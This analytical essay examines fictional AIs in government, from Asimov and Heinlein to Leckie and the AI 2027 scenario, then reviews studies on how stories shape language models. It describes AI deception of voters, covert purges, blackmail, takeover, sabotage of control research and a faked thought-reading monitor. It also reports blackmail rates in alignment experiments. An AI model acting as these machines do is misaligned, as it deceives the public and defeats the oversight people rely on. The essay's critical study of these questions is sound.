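In Isaac Asimov's short story "Evidence" (1946), Stephen Byerley recovers from a serious car accident, becomes a successful district attorney and runs for mayor of a large American city. Only human beings may hold office. Francis Quinn, a political boss, claims that the accident disfigured the real Byerley, who built a humanoid robot that is now running in his place. Quinn says nobody has ever seen the candidate eat or sleep.

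Susan Calvin, who studies robot minds for the only company that makes them, offers Byerley an apple. He bites into it, but this doesn't prove he is human, because a careful designer could have given a robot a stomach. Quinn tries to have him X-rayed in secret, but Byerley wears a device that fogs the picture. Byerley argues that he has a human being's right to refuse a physical examination until his opponents prove he is a robot, which would be hard to prove without examining him.

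That leaves his conduct as evidence. Asimov's robots must obey the Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being. Hitting somebody would therefore prove that Byerley is human, but if he never did, he might be either a robot or a kind man. During a speech that millions are watching, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him, and he does. Calvin declares him human and he wins the election. She later tells him that a robot could have hit the heckler if the heckler was also a robot.

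Calvin would welcome a robot as ruler because it would be incapable of cruelty. Even if she is right, a robot Byerley would have no right to the office. The law barred robots, and he would have won by deceiving the voters about whether it applied to him. Victor Miller in Cheyenne at least told voters about his chatbot. Byerley could reply that the voters got the official whose record they knew and liked, but they chose him believing he was human. A robot who thought the law unfair could have campaigned openly to change it.

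### Good management without consent

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Byerley heads a world government by 2052. Four computers called Machines manage the economy, one for each region of the planet. According to a rereading of the story in Deseret News (2026), the Machines have ended famine and unemployment. Humans still hold the offices, but COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* notes that one of Byerley's deputies regards his own post as mainly administrative.

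Then the Machines start making small mistakes. Byerley cannot trace the cause because their calculations have become too complex for anyone to check, according to the study guide LitCharts. He suspects that the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines, is disobeying their instructions, and he proposes to suppress it. Calvin thinks the mistakes are deliberate. They have damaged companies and prominent people connected with the Society. She thinks the Machines have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole, concluded that humanity needs them, and begun removing their opponents from positions of influence as gently as possible.

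The Machines have no formal authority but enormous influence in practice. The harm they do is slight compared with a famine, but it is still a political purge whose victims get no charge, hearing or appeal. A manager who loses his job after a bad quarter cannot know that his opinions were the real reason. Calvin defends the Machines by arguing that people never controlled their future anyway, because economic forces and the need to survive always decided it. But a drought does not target people for their opinions, and people can study it and publish what they find. Joseph Raz's account of authority requires people to be able to know that following an authority helps them, and the Machines hide the evidence.

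In Iain M. Banks's Culture, a civilisation he described in ten books from 1987 to 2012, vastly intelligent computers called Minds openly run the ships and artificial worlds. Nobody needs to work, and anyone may leave. Banks explained in his 1994 essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" that citizens can call a referendum on any subject, that humans and machines have one vote each, and that whoever the result may affect can vote on local questions. This is close to the all-affected principle, with machines included.

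A referendum is a weak check on Minds because they make countless decisions in the time it takes people to vote. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone, a small intelligent machine, blackmails a champion game player named Gurgeh into a mission that helps to bring down a foreign empire. In the closing lines, the blackmailer turns out to be the drone that accompanied him throughout. The mission does a great deal of good, but Gurgeh never had a fair chance to refuse it. In *Excession* (1996), a ship reads people's thoughts without permission, and the other Minds despise it for doing so. Their disapproval is the only real protection people have. People live very well, but on Philip Pettit's view they are not free, because they depend on the Minds continuing to behave well.

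In Neal Asher's Polity novels, which began with *Gridlinked* (2001), AIs displaced human rulers in a nearly bloodless takeover called the Quiet War. The takeover was easy because the AIs already ran the systems that governments depended on. Most people are richer and live longer under Earth Central, the ruling AI. The people of Earth had no vote on the takeover, but in *The Line of Polity* (2003), rebels on the oppressed planet Masada collect votes from its inhabitants so that the AIs will intervene.

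A government can perhaps gain consent after it has taken power. Many human states began in conquest, and their citizens now accept them as legitimate after generations of free elections. Those citizens, however, can vote a government out. A Polity planet's vote to join would be much stronger evidence of consent if the planet could also vote to leave, and if humans still knew how to run it afterwards.

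### One voter for the whole country

In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), American elections have an electorate of one. In 2008 a computer called Multivac selects Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, as Voter of the Year, an honour he cannot legally decline. It asks him a series of questions, including one about the price of eggs, and uses his answers and the data it already holds to work out how the country would have voted. Muller never chooses a candidate, but he is proud that Americans have exercised their right to vote through him.

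An election gives the winner permission to govern, which a prediction cannot do, even if it is perfect and gives the country the same president with far less trouble. Voters can also change their minds on the way to the polling station, or make a choice there that they did not expect to make.

The idea probably came from the 1952 election, when the computer UNIVAC forecast from early returns that Dwight Eisenhower would win 438 electoral votes. He won 442. People could check that forecast because officials then counted the ballots. Once Multivac replaces the count, nobody can find out whether it made a mistake or somebody bribed a programmer.

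### A revolution led by a man who does not exist

Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is set in a lunar colony of convicts and their descendants, who grow grain for Earth and have no say in the Authority that governs them. The colony's main computer, Mike, has become conscious, and only his repairman, Mannie, has noticed. Mike calculates that the grain exports will lead to food riots within a few years and joins Mannie and two others in planning a revolution. He puts their chance of success at about one in seven.

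Mike runs the telephones, so he can carry the rebels' messages and listen to their enemies. He also invents Adam Selene, a leader the colonists hear on the telephone and later see on video. The rebels win by hurling rocks at Earth with the colony's cargo catapult. They announce that Selene died in the fighting, and after the last bombardment Mike stops responding.

The rebels have a good case, since the Authority rules people who never agreed to it and is starving them, but that does not by itself justify deceiving their own supporters. The colonists agree to follow a brave man, but their leader is actually Mike, a computer that the Authority owns and that could cut off their air. Some would no doubt follow Mike anyway, but he and his friends never ask them.

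Mike doesn't seem to want power. He is lonely and likes jokes, and he joins the revolution largely for the company. Because he falls silent at the end, Heinlein doesn't have to address what a free Moon would owe him. Mike would have an excellent claim to citizenship, but the new government could hardly be independent while one citizen controlled its telephones, accounts and oxygen.

### A machine state at the United Nations

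The machines in "The Second Renaissance" (2003) ask for recognition before they fight. Mahiro Maeda's two-part animated film tells how the world of *The Matrix* came about. A household robot, B1-66ER, kills its owner when he decides to scrap it, and says at its trial that it did not want to die. The court has it destroyed. Governments then begin destroying robots in general, and the survivors found a state called Zero One. Its factories produce better and cheaper goods than any human country's. When human governments blockade it, two machine ambassadors bring the United Nations a plan for peaceful relations and ask for membership, which the assembly refuses. Human forces bomb Zero One, and the machines defeat them and use the surviving humans as a source of energy.

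To join the United Nations, a country needs a recommendation from the Security Council, which any of the five permanent members can veto, and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. A country can exist without being a member, as Switzerland did until 2002. Zero One has territory, a government and extensive foreign trade. International lawyers also expect a state to have a permanent population, and they would have to decide whether machines count as one. The machines' request was modest, because a seat would have let them speak for their own country without giving them a vote in other countries' elections. Fear that machine voters will outnumber humans is a reason to keep machines off the electoral roll in a country such as France, but it is not a reason to refuse to negotiate with them.

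The film also complicates Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that trade could keep the peace between people and AI systems. That argument depends on both sides gaining from trade. In the film, human industries collapse under the competition, so human governments come to see peace as a slow defeat. The wrongs done to the machines entitled them to defend themselves, but didn't give them a right to rule afterwards or to keep the whole human race in tanks.

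### A warship with a fleet captain's rank

Ann Leckie's Imperial Radch trilogy combines command, ambition and recognition more fully than any of these works. The Radch is a human empire that Anaander Mianaai has ruled for three thousand years through thousands of linked bodies. Its intelligent warships act through ancillaries, captured humans whose minds the empire has destroyed so that a ship can use their bodies. The empire stopped expanding only recently. Begley (2019), in *The Imperial Radch Trilogy*, traces this to its meeting with the Presger, aliens whose weapons it could not resist and with whom it made a treaty.

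In *Ancillary Justice* (2013), Anaander's bodies have split into factions that are secretly at war. One body orders the warship *Justice of Toren* to shoot Lieutenant Awn, an officer the ship loves. One of the ship's ancillaries obeys, then shoots the body that gave the order. Anaander destroys the ship, but a single ancillary escapes with what remains of its mind. She calls herself Breq, spends almost twenty years planning revenge, and forces the civil war into the open.

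One faction of Anaander then adopts Breq into her family, makes her a fleet captain and gives her a ship. In *Ancillary Sword* (2014), Breq takes the ship to the Athoek system, where Awn's sister lives. She did not seek the rank and distrusts Anaander, but she uses it to protect plantation workers and the residents of a neglected slum from local officials. At first, most of the people who salute her assume she is human.

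Formally, Breq's authority is better founded than that of almost any other machine in fiction. The empire's ruler appointed her, and her crew has a legal duty to obey. But the ruler is an absolute monarch who took power by conquest, and another part of the same monarch regards Breq as a traitor. An appointment can transfer only the authority the appointer has. Even if Breq's soldiers owe her obedience under Radch law, the people of Athoek, whom the empire conquered, may owe her very little.

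In *Ancillary Mercy* (2015), the hostile faction of Anaander seizes Athoek's space station and executes members of its governing body on a live broadcast. Anaander can override the mind of any ship or station, but Breq and her allies remove the overrides from the station's AI and others. This matters more than Breq's promotion did, because a ship that held a rank still could not refuse to commit a murder while Anaander could control its mind, just as *Justice of Toren* could not.

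Breq then appeals to the treaty, which protects what the Presger call Significant species. Her argument, in outline, is:

1. The treaty restrains humans from harming other Significant species.
2. AIs think and act for themselves, and are not human.
3. They may therefore be a Significant species in their own right.
4. Until the Presger settle the matter, attacking AIs risks breaking the treaty.

Anaander would find it hard to deny that AIs are not human. *Resisting the Empire* (SFRA Review, 2021) points out that Radch society has always called them non-persons and pieces of equipment. She could deny that they are Significant, but she withdraws because the Presger could destroy her empire, and even a small chance of being wrong is too great a risk.

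Breq's claim works because the Presger, who are stronger than both sides, might enforce it. The machines of Zero One arguably had as good a case, but they had no one to frighten the assembly into hearing it. Breq's success is therefore evidence of the Presger's power, and whether her claim is just depends on what AIs are like. She is also asking for AIs to be left alone, which is easier to defend than asking for them to govern. The treaty would recognize AIs collectively as one people, however many there were, so they could not gain votes by making copies.

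Breq's allies proclaim a provisional republic in which, according to SFRA Review, humans are one part of a network of species and no longer at its centre. They do so in an emergency and without an election, so the human residents come under the new state about as suddenly as they came under the old one. In the later novel *Translation State* (2023), a conclave debates whether the treaty should recognise AIs. The republic's representative there is an old warship called *Sphene*, according to a review in Strange Horizons. An AI can therefore argue its own people's case directly, while a human trustee could only do so at second hand.

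The ancillaries are the hardest part. Breq lives in the body of a person the empire seized and effectively killed. She did not choose this body and cannot give it back. But other ships also have ancillaries, and some want more. A republic that represents ships would also have to ask who speaks for the people whose bodies they use.

### An adviser that becomes indispensable

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a forecast of the next few years written as a story. In it, an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher called Agent-4. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work meant to keep it under control. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's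 interests.

Agent-5 gains political influence without ever holding office. OpenBrain lets leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military commanders consult it, and almost all of them talk to it for hours a day. Those who refuse fall behind rivals who use it. It slightly tilts its advice and trades favours, hinting to one politician that a senator would support his plans if he supported hers. It could perhaps stage a coup but holds back because humans might still be able to switch it off. By mid-2028 it needs permission for major decisions but nearly always gets it. It warns American commanders about terrifying Chinese weapons, and they set aside their discomfort about removing humans from decisions. Chinese AIs make the same argument about the Americans in Beijing.

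For a while the government works very well. New medicines arrive every week, and people who lose their jobs are content with what they get in return. Public trust grows with each week without a disaster. But that trust rests on fraud, because Agent-5 has fabricated the evidence that persuaded officials to rely on it, including a tool that appears to read its thoughts and always shows them to be harmless. In this version of the story, the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone.

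The early steps are the most believable, since officials already rely on software they cannot check and fear losing to rivals who rely on it more. The whole sequence is much less likely than any of its parts. If a plot has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, all ten happen only 35% of the time. Vivid details make such a story more convincing but less likely, because each one could turn out differently. For example, the committee would have voted the other way if two members had changed sides. The scenario has a second ending in which OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. A follow-up, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted.

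### Whether stories change what people think

Few experiments isolate a story's effect on public fear of AI, although people often blame *The Terminator* for that fear. In a 2018 survey experiment on autonomous weapons, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have persuaded them, but people who already distrusted armed machines may also have enjoyed the films more.

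*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a design that could separate the two. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of texts. Some packets described an AI system as if it were a person, and others used plainer language. A "Doomsday" packet contained articles about severe risks to society, to test whether one reading session could change opinions at all. The experiment used articles, so it cannot show how fiction affects opinions, but researchers could give one group "The Evitable Conflict" and another a factual summary of the same events, then compare how each group's answers change. They should also repeat the questions months later, since most of the effect in the persuasion experiments described earlier had disappeared by then.

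*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes going beyond reading by simulating a future technology, assigning people to different versions of it and measuring what they do as well as what they think. For example, participants might spend a week dividing real money under an AI that only some groups could overrule. The paper acknowledges serious threats to the validity of such work. For instance, people may treat a simulated ruler as a game.

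### Whether stories change the models trained on them

Language models learn from huge collections of text that include novels and film reviews, so they might learn from fictional machines how an AI is supposed to behave. *AI 2027* says that it is not intended to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses the hope that its story will not come true. One of its passages has nevertheless been used in an experiment on whether models learn from fiction in this way.

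In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including discussion of villains such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus many invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model a situation and two possible actions, one of them harmful. In the question based on *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

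The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

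Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. All four models then went through the same further training in helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with extra bad examples also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one.

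A model that picked at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so 45% does not show that a model had learned to scheme. Choosing between two written answers is also very different from taking an action. The experiment mixed science fiction passages and film summaries with news reports, lectures and research papers, so it does not show how much the fiction contributed.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested stories more directly on Anthropic's own models. They suspected that Claude had blackmailed the fictional executive in the company's 2025 experiments partly because it treated the scenario as the start of a drama and acted as AIs do in dramas. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it. The researchers generated about 12,000 stories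 in which AIs behaved well, many simply about a difficult conversation. Adding these to other training documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. With the best combination of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues are not sure which feature of the stories matters. They wrote many of them to show AIs with good mental health, but any stories about kind AIs might work. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, was a more efficient remedy than the stories. It reduced misconduct across three tests from 22% to about 1%. The company ran all these tests on its own models, so outside replication would help.

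The two studies offer stronger evidence that good examples help than that villains do harm. They also make it harder to interpret a model's statement that it wants no part in government. If its developer trained it on thousands of stories about contented, law-abiding AIs, the statement may show only that the training worked.

### What the plots leave out

Most of these stories center on a few people and one machine. Calvin and Byerley discuss the fate of the world in private, and three people and a computer plan the Moon's revolution. Real institutions involve more people and move more slowly. Albania's Constitutional Court took almost thirteen months to rule that it could not review a minister that was a program. *AI 2027* is unusual in depicting a committee, and it shows how ordinary people with deadlines and a competitor could make a terrible decision by majority vote.

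Lawsuits over harm done by machines are even rarer in this fiction. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines ruin careers and nobody claims compensation. In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, Mike's rocks kill people on Earth, and no court has to decide whether Mannie, the new government or the computer's old owner should compensate the victims. The omission does little harm to the story, because readers want to know whether the Moon will be free. But a legislator who gave an AI any powers would have to decide who is liable before the first accident.

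Stories about machines in politics tend to lose sight of who owns the machine. Somebody paid for Byerley's body, and the only company that makes robot brains ought to have a record of the sale. Mike belongs to the government he overthrows. In reality, the supplier may have the most power. OpenAI shut down Miller's chatbot in the middle of his campaign, so a novel in which a robot mayor stops working because his developer has changed its terms of use would be closer to current events than most.

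Many copies of one mind are difficult to write about. Leckie told her publisher, Orbit Books, that the thought of depicting a ship with hundreds or thousands of bodies kept her from starting for a long time. She made it manageable by following the one body that survived. Other writers avoid the difficulty by giving their machine a single public persona, such as Adam Selene, or by treating all the copies as one character, as *AI 2027* largely does. If Byerley had been software, Quinn could have bought a copy and entered it as a rival candidate, and Asimov's election would have gone very differently.
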